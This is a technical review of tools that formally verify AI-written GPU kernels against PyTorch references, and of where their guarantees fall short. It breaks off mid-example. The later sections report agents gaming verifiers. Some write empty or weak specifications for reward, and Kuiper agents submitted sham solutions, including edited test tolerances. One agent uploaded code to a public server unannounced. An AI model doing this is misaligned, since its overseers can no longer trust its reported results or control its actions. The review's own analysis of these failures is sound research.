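Driscoll and colleagues noticed that some illegal reads don't cause errors on NVIDIA GPUs. In one example, 64 threads read from a shared array with 48 entries. The last 16 threads read past the end, but on three generations of hardware they received zeros, which the program never used. Ordinary tests passed, and NVIDIA's memory checker can miss the error. Volta rejects such code, which could break on a future GPU.

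### Fixed sizes and a single thread block

A positive result from Volta covers every real-valued input, but only under these conditions:

- **All sizes are fixed.** The user specifies the tensor shapes and the number of threads. A proof for rows of 512 entries gives no assurance about rows of 513.
- **The data cannot steer the program.** This excludes sorting and top-k, the operation that failed in Anthropic's 2025 incident.
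- **The instructions are on Volta's list.** The list has no square roots of unknown values, which rules out RMSNorm and LayerNorm. It also lacks atomic additions and the asynchronous copies that many of the newest kernels use.
- **Number formats don't matter.** Volta treats a conversion from fp32 to bf16, or between any other floating-point formats, as doing nothing.
- **Only the first thread block counts.** Volta compares block 0 of the old kernel with block 0 of the new one and assumes that the other blocks behave alike.

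The last condition leaves a large gap. The AI-written convolution computes 302,500 columns of output in tiles of 128, so the final tile has only 36 columns. A mistake in how the kernel handles that partial tile would not show up in block 0. An agent could write a kernel that does the right calculation in block 0 and nothing anywhere else, and Volta would accept it, because the branch depends on the block number, which is known in advance, and so breaks none of the other rules. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a user could check the blocks separately and in parallel, though for very large models this might take too much computation.

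In *RACER* (October 2026), Vu and Tan measured how much these limits matter. Their tool also executes PTX symbolically over the real numbers, but it runs every block, follows data through several kernel launches, and supports atomic additions and asynchronous copies. They applied it to 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Developers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of the new bugs when the paper appeared.

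Volta detected nine of the 82 bugs. In 41 cases it stopped at an instruction it did not support. Four cases required support for several kernel launches, and in three the two kernels divided their outputs differently among blocks, so block 0 of one did not match block 0 of the other. The comparison favours RACER because the set contains only bugs that turned up while Vu and Tan were using RACER. The results still show that Volta's benchmarks were much easier to analyse than typical production code.

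Running every block makes the check slower, so RACER reuses proofs. If the formulas for two output cells differ only in which inputs they use, one proof covers both. For one kernel with 8,192 outputs, 16 proofs were enough, and the check took 71 seconds instead of running past its ten-minute limit.

One of the bugs is almost impossible to find by comparing outputs within a tolerance. A normalization kernel in the FlagGems library stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a small constant, and later recovered v from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel computed 1/r² + ε, which is too large by 2ε, or 0.00002 for a typical ε of 10⁻⁵. A test has to allow rounding errors of that size. Over the reals there is no rounding, so any difference in the formulas counts as an error.

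RACER gave a clean result for 1,698 kernels, or 70.5%. It rejected 499 others without running them, and the rest timed out or showed a possible problem. "Clean" means that RACER proved equivalence for at least one set of shapes and found no sign of a bug in the others it tried. What a clean result means also depends on the reference. A language model wrote the reference for some kernels. For others, Vu and Tan compared the kernel with itself under different settings, which would miss a mistake that affects both settings equally.

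### Checking with an SMT solver

Volta needs a reference written as a GPU kernel, but most references are a few lines of PyTorch. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes early work at Gimlet Labs on a tool that accepts PyTorch directly. The tool extracts the graph of operations from each program, expands any Triton kernels, breaks large operations into basic ones and reduces those to formulas about single numbers. Z3 then searches for an input on which the formulas differ.

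On KernelBench's Level 1 tasks, Volta proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed bugs in two that had passed numerical tests. One of the two used a truncated constant, which caused an error about a hundredth of a typical tolerance. Volta works only on kernels without loops, so it covers just part of what agents write.

The truncated constant also shows that equality over the reals can be a strict test. Volta and similar tools keep constants exact, so they treat 0.7071 and 0.70710678 as different numbers, even in a bf16 kernel that would round both to the same value. An engineer may need to decide whether such a difference matters before treating it as a bug.

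Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, simplify the solver's task by checking one output at a time. Their tool, Dirigo, picks one output position and compares the two kernels' formulas for it over every possible input, whereas an ordinary test compares every output for a single input. Dirigo can then check other positions as time allows. They call this enumerative checking. It relies on the observation that a kernel bug usually affects many outputs, even if only rare inputs reveal it.

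One of their examples should add 64 partial results per output, but its loop stops a step early and adds only 32. The next operation is GELU, an activation function that is almost zero for inputs below about −3. On KernelBench's inputs, both the full and half sums are well below −3, so GELU maps them to nearly the same number. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest error was 0.0005, a twentieth of the benchmark's original tolerance. Dirigo can detect the bug from a single output, because a sum of 64 terms and a sum of 32 terms are different functions. Z3 then finds an input that makes the difference large.

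They ran Dirigo on 6,988 programs from Sakana AI's archive, all of which solve Level 2 tasks and had passed KernelBench's test:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| No bug in the outputs checked (at least five) | 3,341 |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 |
| Outside what Dirigo supports | 1,872 |

Of the 600 buggy programs, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, mostly through data races, misused warp instructions or reads outside an array. The other 226 computed the wrong function. For each of those, Biberstein and colleagues ran the original programs on the solver's input and confirmed that the outputs differed. Dirigo exposed 218 of them at the first output position it tried.

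That figure probably overstates how widespread bugs usually are. The archive contains many near-copies of the same solution, and 135 of the 226 programs, from just three tasks, share one kind of mistake. Two other bugs affected only about 0.3% and 0.1% of the outputs, and Dirigo found them because it checks the edges of blocks and tensors first. A check of a few outputs would probably miss a deliberate fault in a single, ordinary-looking position.

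Checking every output removes that doubt, and Dirigo did so for 1,646 programs. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that, on 40 processor threads, this check would take less than an hour for 58% of the programs in which Dirigo found no bug and about seven years for the slowest.

### Mirage: random tests in finite arithmetic

A program that searches through many candidate kernels needs a faster check. Mirage, which searches for faster versions of tensor programs, runs random tests using a finite number system, in which rounding cannot occur, instead of the real numbers.

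Arithmetic modulo a prime p uses only the integers from 0 to p − 1, and results wrap around at p. Two polynomials that are algebraically the same always give the same result. Two polynomials that differ modulo p and have degree at most d agree on at most d/p of all inputs, so a few random inputs can tell them apart with near certainty. As with FpSan, reordering a sum doesn't change the result.

Exponentials need a second prime, and *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (Li and Wu, 2025) explains why one is not enough. Suppose p = 7 and 2^x stands in for e^x. The rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y) should hold, but it fails for x = y = 5. On the left, 2⁵ = 32 wraps to 4, and 4 · 4 = 16 wraps to 2. On the right, x + y = 10 wraps to 3, and 2³ = 8 wraps to 1. The results differ because powers of 2 repeat every three steps modulo 7, while the exponent wraps at seven.

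Mirage fixes this by reducing exponents modulo a second prime q that divides p − 1. It stores every value as a pair, one number modulo p and one modulo q, and uses the second number only inside exponents. With p = 7 and q = 3, both 5s become 2 in the exponent. The two sides now agree on 2, since 2² · 2² = 16 is 2 modulo 7, and 2 + 2 = 4 is 1 modulo 3, which gives 2¹ = 2.

Equivalent programs always pass this test, so Mirage never rejects a correct candidate, but it can accept a wrong one by chance. *Mirage* (2024) proves that if the difference between the programs contains k exponential terms, a single test accepts a wrong candidate with probability at most about 1 − 1/k. For k = 100, this bound is 99%, and lowering it to one in a million takes roughly 1,400 tests.

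The bound that Li and Wu prove also depends on the size of the primes. For a plain sum of k exponentials and a large prime q, the chance that a test passes by luck is at most about q^(−1/(k−1)). With 100 terms and a 64-bit prime, this bound is about 64%, so 31 tests would lower it to about one in a million. Their bound for fractions, which softmax needs, is weaker. They also state a number theory conjecture that, if true, would make even a single test almost always right.

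Mirage's implementation does not meet the conditions of its theorem. To run quickly on a GPU, it uses p = 227 and q = 113 and performs one test. The theorem requires q to be larger than dk⁴, where d is the degree of the polynomials, and 113 is too small once k reaches 4. The paper reports that no wrong candidate had passed in practice, perhaps because Mirage compares every element of the output and a wrong candidate would have to match all of them by chance. Its developers planned to add a check with the full guarantee for the candidate finally selected. *Prism* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), later work by some of the same people, instead verifies candidates by rewriting them with the laws of algebra.

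Mirage's test also covers fewer operations than Volta does. It cannot handle ReLU or the running maximum in online softmax, because finite arithmetic has no useful notion of "larger", and it allows only one exponential on each path from input to output. The test compares diagrams of operations before Mirage assigns memory, inserts barriers or generates CUDA code, so it cannot detect a missing barrier, which Volta would detect in the finished PTX.

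### What equality over the reals cannot detect

All of these tools ignore rounding, so they cannot distinguish an accurate kernel from an inaccurate one. Suppose an agent speeds up a long sum by keeping the running total in bf16 instead of fp32. Volta ignores the extra conversions, obtains the same formula as before and accepts the change. But the bf16 total can be badly wrong. For example, a running sum of 1,024 ones stops at 256. An agent rewarded for fast kernels that Volta accepts has an incentive to make this change.

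One of the matrix multiplication kernels that Claude Code wrote uses tensor cores, which do not multiply fp32 numbers at full precision. If the reference kernel multiplies them at full precision, the new kernel is less accurate. Volta's proof would hold equally for TF32, fp16 or bf16, so the proof alone cannot show whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

The second blind spot is overflow. In the earlier example, the naive softmax returns NaN in fp32 for four scores of 100, while the online one correctly returns 0.25. With four scores of 88, each exponential fits in fp32 but their sum overflows, so the naive kernel divides a finite number by infinity and returns zero everywhere, which is harder to notice than NaN. Scores of −110 cause underflow instead, because all the exponentials round to zero and the naive kernel divides zero by zero.

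Volta proves these two kernels equivalent, so it would accept a change from the online version back to the naive one, even though the naive one can fail on large scores. An ordinary numerical test might miss this failure too. KernelBench draws its softmax inputs between 0 and 1, where both kernels work well, so an agent's rewrite could pass both the proof and the test and still fail in a model with large scores. A tester who knows about the problem can add large inputs, but ruling out the failure for all inputs requires a proof about floating-point values.

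A third omission is repeatability. RACER accepts atomic additions because their order doesn't affect an exact sum. The order does affect a floating-point sum, so a kernel that returns different bits on every run can still count as equivalent to a deterministic one.

Driscoll and colleagues defend the use of real numbers by arguing that a checker requiring floating-point equality would reject most aggressive optimizations, and that developers and compilers already treat tensor entries as real numbers when they optimize. In their view, error bounds that hold for every input don't help much, because contrived inputs make the worst-case error enormous. Tools such as numoracle avoid this problem by calculating a separate bound for each input, but only for inputs that someone tests. The two kinds of check complement each other, since Volta can find a wrong formula whose effect is smaller than rounding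 error, while numoracle can find a correct formula computed too imprecisely.

### From PTX to machine code

NVIDIA's closed-source compiler, ptxas, turns PTX into machine code for a particular GPU model. It chooses which values to keep in registers, selects machine instructions and reorders them to reduce the time spent waiting for memory. A mistake in any of these steps could change a kernel's results after the kernel has passed Volta's check.

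Volta and RACER stop at PTX because it is the lowest level that NVIDIA documents fully enough to model. Checking PTX instead of the source code also covers the earlier compilation steps. If Triton or the first half of NVIDIA's CUDA compiler introduces a wrong calculation, the error is already in the PTX.

Even a correct translation can change the arithmetic. NVIDIA's rules for PTX let ptxas merge a multiplication and a following addition into one instruction that rounds only once, unless the code prevents it. The merged instruction gives the same result over the reals, so Volta's conclusion still holds, but the output bits may differ. Even a checker that modelled rounding perfectly would have to account for this optional merging.

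The translation from PTX to machine code can also change after verification. Programs can ship their kernels as PTX and leave the last step to the graphics driver on the user's machine, so a new driver or GPU may lead to different machine code for the same verified PTX. Running the finished program on the target hardware does test the translation, but only for the inputs and software version used.

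The rest of the trusted base, which is smaller but not negligible, includes the GPU, Volta's description of what each PTX instruction does, and the code that compares the formulas. Like Alive2, Volta produces no proof that an independent program could check, so it does not meet the de Bruijn criterion.

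## LARK: machine-checked proofs written by AI agents

Volta can compare only the kinds of formulas that its algebra covers, and anyone who relies on its answer has to trust its code. A proof in a proof assistant such as Lean has neither limitation, but writing one used to take too much work for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took roughly twenty person-years (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*). AI agents can now write proofs like this. Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so an agent that makes one has to try again but cannot produce a false theorem.

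The idea of delivering a program with a proof dates from the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system can safely run binary code from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the code's supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys it, and the operating system checks the proof before running the code. Necula stresses in *Proof-Carrying Code* that this check is quick and needs no cryptography or outside authority. Early policies mostly covered memory and type safety. For a rewritten GPU kernel, the policy also has to specify what the kernel computes.

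In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents try to prove that a kernel written in PTX, CUDA or HIP (AMD's counterpart of CUDA) computes the same function as a PyTorch reference over the reals, for every input of one fixed shape. If Lean accepts the proof, LARK issues a certificate. If the agents run out of attempts or money, LARK rejects the kernel, which may still be correct.

### A matrix multiplication with one barrier missing

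The paper's main example is a PTX kernel of about 300 lines, written by a language model, that multiplies two fp16 matrices. Each thread block is a single warp of 32 threads and computes one tile of the output. In each of 16 loop iterations, the threads copy a slice of each matrix into shared memory, load the slices into registers and multiply them on the tensor cores.

Every thread must finish reading the current slice before the next pass. The faulty version lacks the barrier that enforces this, so a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one still needs. The kernel can still pass every test if the whole warp happens to finish reading before any thread writes, but PTX does not guarantee that order.

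LARK tries to prove that the kernel has no data races before it analyzes what the kernel computes. The proof attempt fails for the faulty version, and LARK reports two threads that access the same cell of shared memory. Once the barrier is back, the agents can prove that the kernel returns the matrix product.

### A GPU model fixed in advance

A proof about a kernel needs a precise definition of what the kernel does. Zhang and colleagues set that definition once for each language, before LARK receives any kernel, so an agent cannot change it to suit a particular proof.

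LARK's model of a GPU tracks each thread's registers and position in the program, along with the different kinds of memory. Registers hold exact real numbers, plus −∞, which kernels use as the starting value of a running maximum. A kernel faults if it divides by zero, reads uninitialized memory, or leaves threads waiting at different barriers. LARK certifies only kernels that provably never fault.

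Each instruction has its own definition, which the researchers compared with a real GPU on random inputs and boundary cases. They found that they had defined one instruction as e^x, but the hardware computes 2^x. With the wrong definition, Lean could have accepted a softmax kernel that used powers of 2 where it needed powers of e.

A translator, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, then converts the kernel's text into data that Lean can use. A second program converts the data back into text, which must match the original byte for byte, so users have to trust only the second program. For PTX, that program has 320 lines, compared with 1,405 for the translator.

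LARK rejects any kernel that uses an instruction outside its tables. The tables omit bf16, 8-bit formats, atomic additions, asynchronous copies and the newest matrix instructions, so LARK cannot verify many of the fastest kernels in use today. Extending it is slow but feasible. Adding CUDA to the PTX version took at most 39 person-days, and HIP then needed about a third as many new lines as CUDA.

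### From race freedom to the PyTorch function

Like Volta, LARK runs the threads one at a time in a single order, each until it reaches a barrier. This is valid only if the kernel has no data races, which LARK has to prove in Lean.

Call the stretch between two barriers a phase. Let W(s) be the set of memory locations that thread s writes during the phase, and R(s) the set that it reads. For every phase and every two different threads s and t, the proof must show that

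W(s) ∩ W(t) = ∅ and W(s) ∩ R(t) = ∅.

The same must hold for different warps and different blocks. In most kernels, an address is a simple polynomial in the thread number and the loop counters, and the translator can generate the proof itself. When it can't, an agent tries to write the proof. Unlike Volta's default check, the proof covers every block.

The agents then have to connect the kernel to the PyTorch reference. In Lean, the kernel is a list of instructions that move numbers between registers and jump back to labels, while the reference is a single matrix product. One agent therefore reorganizes the instruction list into a program with proper loops, a step called segmentation. In the matrix multiplication, twelve cases become one loop body that runs four times, inside an outer loop that runs 16 times.

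LARK requires an agent to prove in Lean that the reorganized program always ends in the same state as the original instruction list. Two runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ended because a mistake in the model's segmentation made the proof impossible.

With loops in place, the agents can use induction. For the matrix multiplication, the natural claim is that after j passes of the outer loop, the running total for row r and column c is

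Σ A(r, k) · B(k, c), for k from 1 to 16j.

The total is zero before the first pass. If the claim holds after j passes, the next pass adds the next 16 products, so it holds after j + 1. After 16 passes the total includes all 256 products, so it is the correct entry of the matrix product.

Segmentation reduces token use on complicated kernels. Without it, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used 29% more input tokens when proving a FlashAttention kernel correct. For ReLU and a plain matrix multiplication, the model used fewer tokens without segmentation.

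Fixed code generates the theorem from the task's list of arguments, with their shapes, number formats and memory layouts, so the agents cannot choose what to prove. The theorem is roughly that for every input x, and every starting state that holds x in the right place, the kernel has no races, finishes without a fault and leaves f(x) in the output, where f is a Lean definition of the PyTorch reference. A separate proof establishes that such a starting state always exists, because otherwise the theorem could be true of any kernel. LARK also rejects proofs that contain Lean's placeholder for a missing step or that add new axioms.

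### What a certificate takes on trust

LARK exports each certificate as a Lean project that anyone can recheck without LARK's own software. The theorem therefore meets the de Bruijn criterion. To conclude that the kernel works on a real GPU, a user also has to trust:

- the definitions of the GPU and its instructions, and the vendor's compiler
- a result from the literature on parallel programs, that a race-free kernel ends in the same state whatever order its threads run in, which Zhang and colleagues rely on but did not prove in Lean
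- the program that converts the data back into text
- the task's list of arguments, and the fixed definitions that place the inputs in memory and read the output
- Lean and its standard axioms
- the Lean definition of the PyTorch reference

An AI agent writes the definition of the PyTorch reference, and no proof covers it. LARK tests the definition by evaluating it in fp64 on random inputs and comparing the results with PyTorch's. Like KernelBench's tests, this can miss errors that the chosen inputs don't expose. If all the random inputs were positive, for example, an agent could define ReLU as a function that returns its input unchanged, and Lean would then certify a kernel that does the same. The risk is smaller than when a kernel is tested this way, because the definition is short enough for a person to realistically read, doesn't depend on the kernel, and serves every kernel written for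 that task.

The paper is inconsistent about who wrote the GPU model. The main text says that agents generated none of it, but a table in the appendix lists both humans and agents as its producers.

The model also has unlimited memory, so a kernel that writes past the end of its output buffer can still receive a certificate, even though it might overwrite other data on a real GPU. Users need a separate memory check to catch such writes.

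Like any proof over the reals, LARK's theorem does not cover floating-point effects such as rounding and overflow. LARK leaves these to an ordinary GPU test against PyTorch and reports the test's tolerance next to the theorem. To avoid false alarms over some rounded constants, such as log₂ e, it lets the kernel's author mark four of them, which it treats as exact and lists in the report.

### Which kernels the agents could prove

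Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on the KernelCraft benchmark. Its Level 1 has 12 single operations, far fewer than KernelBench's Level 1. Its five Level 2 tasks combine several operations, as in FlashAttention. The researchers generated one kernel for each task and language in advance, so every model worked on the same code.

| Model | Tasks | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 12 at Level 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
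| GLM 5.3 Flash | 12 at Level 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12 at Level 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 at Level 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 at Level 2 | 5 | not tried | not tried |
| GLM 5.3 | 5 at Level 2 | 1 | not tried | not tried |

All the models proved functions such as ReLU that treat each number separately. Only the two GLM models proved softmax and the normalizations, where threads have to cooperate. On PTX and CUDA, every model failed on batched matrix multiplication and on one kind of convolution. The researchers found no error in those kernels, but the proofs were too long because each block has four warps and each warp runs a long chain of tensor-core steps. GLM 5.3 did prove batched matrix multiplication on HIP, where the kernel used a single group of 64 threads per block.

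Writing the proofs takes a lot of tokens. On PTX, GLM 5.3 averaged 315 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens per proved Level 1 kernel. Opus 5.5 averaged 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens on the harder Level 2 kernels. Nearly all of the input is earlier conversation that LARK resends on every turn, and most of it is read from a cache. Including failed attempts, GLM 5.3 cost $73 per proved kernel on PTX and CUDA.

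Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification now keeps pace with generation. That is fair for a finished kernel, but not for every candidate in a search like Meta's. There, it makes more sense to discard most candidates with quick tests and prove only the winner correct.

On an H100 GPU, the 17 certified PTX kernels were on average 2.6 times as fast as code generated by PyTorch's own compiler, and 11 of the 14 with a counterpart in a vendor's library were faster than that counterpart. But the tensors were small, and most of the kernels finished in under 6 microseconds. On batched matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which uses instructions that LARK rejects, was 1.3 times as fast as the certified code.

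To see whether faulty kernels could slip through, the researchers made 42 mutants of certified ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication kernels. LARK rejected all of them:

| How LARK rejected the mutant | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Automatic checks before any agent ran | 11 |
| A data race, with the two threads identified | 10 |
| Agents concluded that the kernel computes a different function | 18 |
| Lean refused the theorem's statement | 3 |

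The result is informative only because LARK had certified the original versions. The 18 rejections that depend on an agent's judgement are a limited weakness, because a wrong judgement can deny a correct kernel its certificate but can't give a faulty kernel one. In the other experiments, agents wrongly called a correct kernel faulty three times, and a second agent overruled them each time.

The table shows the final runs, after the researchers had corrected the theorem's premises and the way LARK reads a kernel's output. Both are part of the trusted base, so Lean cannot catch mistakes in them.

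### Ten production kernels, mostly altered

Zhang and colleagues also tested LARK on ten kernels from five open-source projects, including the serving engines vLLM and SGLang. LARK certified nine, four with GLM 5.3 and five with Opus 5.5, and rejected the tenth because of a data race.

The researchers edited all ten published kernels before giving them to LARK. Most of the edits changed only how the code was written, but nine kernels also had changes that can affect what they compute, and eight of those are among the nine that LARK certified. Some of these changes are small, such as treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit, which makes no difference at the sizes tested. Others remove a central part of the kernel. One vLLM kernel is designed to multiply by weights stored in 4 bits, but the researchers removed the step that unpacks them, so its certificate covers an ordinary fp16 multiplication. Only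 SGLang's combined addition and RMSNorm kernel kept its original behaviour in full.

The rejected kernel computes softmax in llm.c, a small training program. In its last step, each thread reads a cell of the output row before checking whether its position is inside the row. Threads whose positions are past the end all read the last cell, which another thread is writing at the same time. GLM 5.3 found that thread 0 reads cell 50,256 while thread 80 writes it.

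The threads that read this cell too early discard the value, so the race never changes the output, and no test that compares outputs could find it. LARK still rejects the kernel because its rule depends only on which locations the threads access. Finding the race took 9.8 million input tokens, about a tenth of what a proof would have taken. After the researchers changed one line so that threads read only inside the row, Opus 5.5 proved the kernel correct.

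### ProofWright: annotating CUDA code afterwards

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier taken a lighter approach. Its agent takes a finished CUDA kernel and adds annotations for VerCors, an existing program verifier. The annotations specify which memory each thread may use. Every location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs the full permission to write to a location and any nonzero fraction to read it, so two threads can share a location only if neither writes to it. VerCors then uses an SMT solver to check that the kernel respects these permissions and stays within array bounds.

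The researchers tried this on kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks. VerCors verified that 74 were free of data races and illegal memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. For another 17, the annotations looked reasonable but the solver was unstable. In one correct kernel, the solver failed on a long sum but succeeded when the researchers deleted two terms. For the remaining nine, the agent could not work out the permissions.

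The agent depended heavily on a guide that it had written from worked examples and updated after each success, with a person reviewing the changes. It verified 13 kernels when given the examples without the guide, and none when given only the VerCors documentation and a list of common errors.

ProofWright proved far fewer kernels equivalent to their references. It succeeded on 14, nearly all of them functions like ReLU in which each thread computes one output. For three loss functions, it verified the part that treats each number separately but not the sum that follows.

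The equivalence check also relies on a language model for one unproved translation. Fixed code first translates the PyTorch program into a definition in the proof assistant Rocq. An agent then writes a second definition, meant to describe the CUDA kernel, and proves that the two agree. Both definitions use integers, so the proof doesn't cover rounding. Finally, a language model translates the result into a VerCors annotation, and VerCors checks the kernel against it. Chatterjee and colleagues checked the model's translation by comparing the annotations with the definitions by hand.

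In one of the paper's examples, the annotation does not match the Rocq definition. The Rocq definition of ReLU is (x + |x|)/2, which is correct. The annotation is printed as x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x is 2. The printed kernel contains the same wrong formula, so it satisfies the annotation. The missing brackets may be only a typo in the paper, but VerCors could not detect this error in a real annotation.

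### Kuiper: writing kernels in a verified language

*Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which agents write a kernel and its proof together. The language is built inside F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For a simple matrix multiplication, the programmer declares that each thread may read both input matrices and write one cell of the output, and that this cell will hold the correct dot product. F* checks the claim, Kuiper's libraries extend it from one thread to the whole matrix, and a separate tool then produces CUDA code. One proof can cover many number formats, memory layouts and tile sizes, whereas a LARK certificate covers one kernel at one size.

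Martínez and Sorensen, who also audited KernelBench's tests, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 write Kuiper solutions to all 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks. The agents wrote and tested a kernel, then added the specification and the proof. A person planned the work, reviewed every solution and helped when the agents got stuck, so the process was less automatic than LARK's.

Much of the effort went into reusable parts. After the agents verified mean squared error, which applies a function to each pair of numbers and adds up the results, verifying three other loss functions took about 60 lines each.

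According to the paper's text, 14 solutions are proved against exact specifications, which fix the floating-point result completely, and the other 86 against approximate ones. Exact specifications work for operations such as ReLU and maximum. However, the paper's list of tasks marks 22 as exact, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

An approximate specification uses a relation written ≈, as in

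result ≈ mean squared error of the inputs,

where the right-hand side is a real number. As in *RESOLVE*, the rules for ≈ follow the algebra and ignore rounding, so they put no limit on the error. When the simple matrix-vector kernel failed KernelBench's test, the agents switched to Kahan summation, and the specification did not change, because both versions satisfy it. For these 86 tasks, only KernelBench's test checks the size of the error.

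Kuiper's guarantees have other gaps. Martínez and colleagues describe them as "far from foundational", partly because NVIDIA has published no official mathematical definition of CUDA. Kuiper does not prove that a kernel finishes. It also cannot express the rule that all threads must wait at the same barrier instruction, so it can accept a kernel in which half the threads wait at one barrier and half at another. The guarantees also depend on the correctness of F*, its SMT solver and the tool that produces the CUDA code. The solutions to the 100 tasks leave a few technical steps unproved.

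Some handwritten Kuiper matrix multiplication kernels are competitive with cuBLAS in speed, but the agents' kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

All three systems move the main risk from the kernel to the specification. A softmax specification that required only outputs between 0 and 1 would be true of softmax and easy to prove, but a kernel that returns all zeros would also satisfy it.

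A specification can also be empty, because if a kernel's precondition can never hold, any claim about what happens afterwards is true. ProofWright's agent writes its own preconditions, so the researchers added basic checks for obviously impossible ones. They did not confirm that the preconditions were as permissive as possible. For instance, an agent that required exactly 256 threads per block would get a valid proof that doesn't apply to a launch with 128.

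Training can push models towards empty specifications, because an empty specification that passes the verifier can earn more reward than a serious attempt that fails. The system in *SpecRL* (2026), which trains a model to write specifications for existing programs, therefore gives a score of zero to postconditions that are always true and preconditions that are always false. It also gives zero if the model changes the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

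Models can also exploit specifications written by people. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for code that passed a verifier quickly began to give short, repetitive answers. Some specifications were so weak that trivial code satisfied them. In one task, which seems to have involved the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier correctly accepted these programs because they met the specifications.

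Outside GPU work, the problem is often harder because no reference program exists. Lim and colleagues had agents produce machine-checked proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and found hundreds of bugs in the process. They used fuzz harnesses as specifications, which are short programs that people had written to feed random inputs to a library. A harness may cover only one sequence of calls, but users who see "verified" may assume the whole library is safe.

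A rewritten kernel at least comes with a PyTorch program that defines the correct output. Martínez and Sorensen told their agents to reuse existing specifications where possible, which left fewer for a person to review. They found that agents seldom wrote weak specifications if the instructions made clear that verification was required. They also suggest having agents write several specifications independently and comparing them.

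### Sham solutions

Early in the Kuiper project, agents repeatedly submitted solutions that avoided the verified kernel. Some were Python programs that called the PyTorch reference. Others contained handwritten CUDA that bypassed the Kuiper kernel, or replaced KernelBench's test with one whose tolerance the agent had adjusted until its solution passed. A valid proof would not have exposed these, because it did not cover the code that ran.

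Martínez and Sorensen wrote rules banning these tricks. They required every solution to call KernelBench's original test, and told the agents that the goal was to improve Kuiper as well as to solve the tasks. A script searched each solution for F* commands that accept a claim without proof. They sometimes also ran a "skeptic" agent that looked for suspicious solutions, but a human reviewer made the final decision on each one. Dealing with sham solutions took a significant share of the agents' and the reviewer's time.

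The agents also caused problems outside the proofs. One uploaded a branch of the code to a public server without telling anyone. Afterward, the researchers required confirmation for any use of the network.

LARK's byte-for-byte comparison ties the theorem to the exact text of the kernel, which makes it harder to substitute a different kernel, but it does not guarantee that a larger program calls the kernel. One of the AI-generated programs in the *KernelMutate* tests contained a custom kernel that never ran, so a certificate for that kernel would have had no bearing on the program's output. Whoever installs a certified kernel still has to check that the program uses it, with the shapes and memory layouts that the theorem assumes.

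## Proofs about floating-point values instead of real numbers

LARK's theorem treats every number as exact, and Zhang and colleagues leave rounding and overflow to tests. A proof can account for rounding either by showing that two programs return the same floating-point values or by limiting how far rounding can move a result from the exact one.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) take the first approach in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. In their system, AI agents write CUDA kernels for KernelBench tasks and try to prove in Lean that each kernel returns the same fp32 values as a specification taken from the PyTorch program.

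### Two fixed translators

The agents write the CUDA code, but no language model helps translate the PyTorch program or the kernel into Lean. A standard tool turns the PyTorch program into a graph of operations, and a fixed table maps each operation to a definition in the Lean library *TorchLean* (2026). If an operation is not in the table, the translator reports an error. In LARK, by contrast, an agent writes the definition of the reference.

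A second translator handles a small part of CUDA. It turns the kernel into a sequential program that runs the threads one after another between barriers. This translation is valid only if the kernel has no data races. The program is written in the language of *Velvet*, a verifier that Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues built inside Lean. The theorem to prove is that every output cell finally holds the value given in the specification.

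Lean's automatic methods run first. If they fail, a prover agent has 300 seconds to finish the proof or explain how the kernel differs from the specification. VerCors, the verifier that ProofWright also uses, separately checks the original CUDA code for races and illegal memory accesses. A task counts as solved if one kernel passes both checks within five rounds.

### Leaving the exponential uninterpreted

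The floating-point standard fixes the result of every addition, multiplication and division, so Lean proofs can treat these operations exactly. For functions such as e^x, the standard only recommends correct rounding. Rounding e^x correctly requires enough extra digits to determine which side of a halfway point between two adjacent floating-point numbers the exact value is on, and the number of digits needed isn't known in advance. GPU libraries therefore return results for these functions that may be slightly inaccurate.

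Browne and colleagues handle this by making the exponential an uninterpreted function. In the proof it is just a symbol, E, and Lean knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. For the sigmoid function, both the kernel and the specification compute

1 / (1 + E(−x)),

so Lean can prove them equal without knowing anything else about E. Both models in the study solved this task quickly, with no help from the prover agent.

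The system would reject a kernel that computes E(x) / (1 + E(x)), although it is the same function as the other version over the reals. For x = 100, this kernel overflows and returns NaN, while the other version correctly returns 1.

The theorem holds for any function E, as long as both sides use the same one. They do if PyTorch and the kernel call the same library routine on the same GPU, but they may not if the reference runs on a CPU.

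### Negative zero, NaN and a faster exponential

Browne and colleagues describe three rejected kernels that an ordinary test would probably have accepted. Some would matter much more in practice than others.

One kernel multiplies matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Claude Opus 5 wrote the last step as

```c
(y < 0.0f) ? 0.0f : y
```

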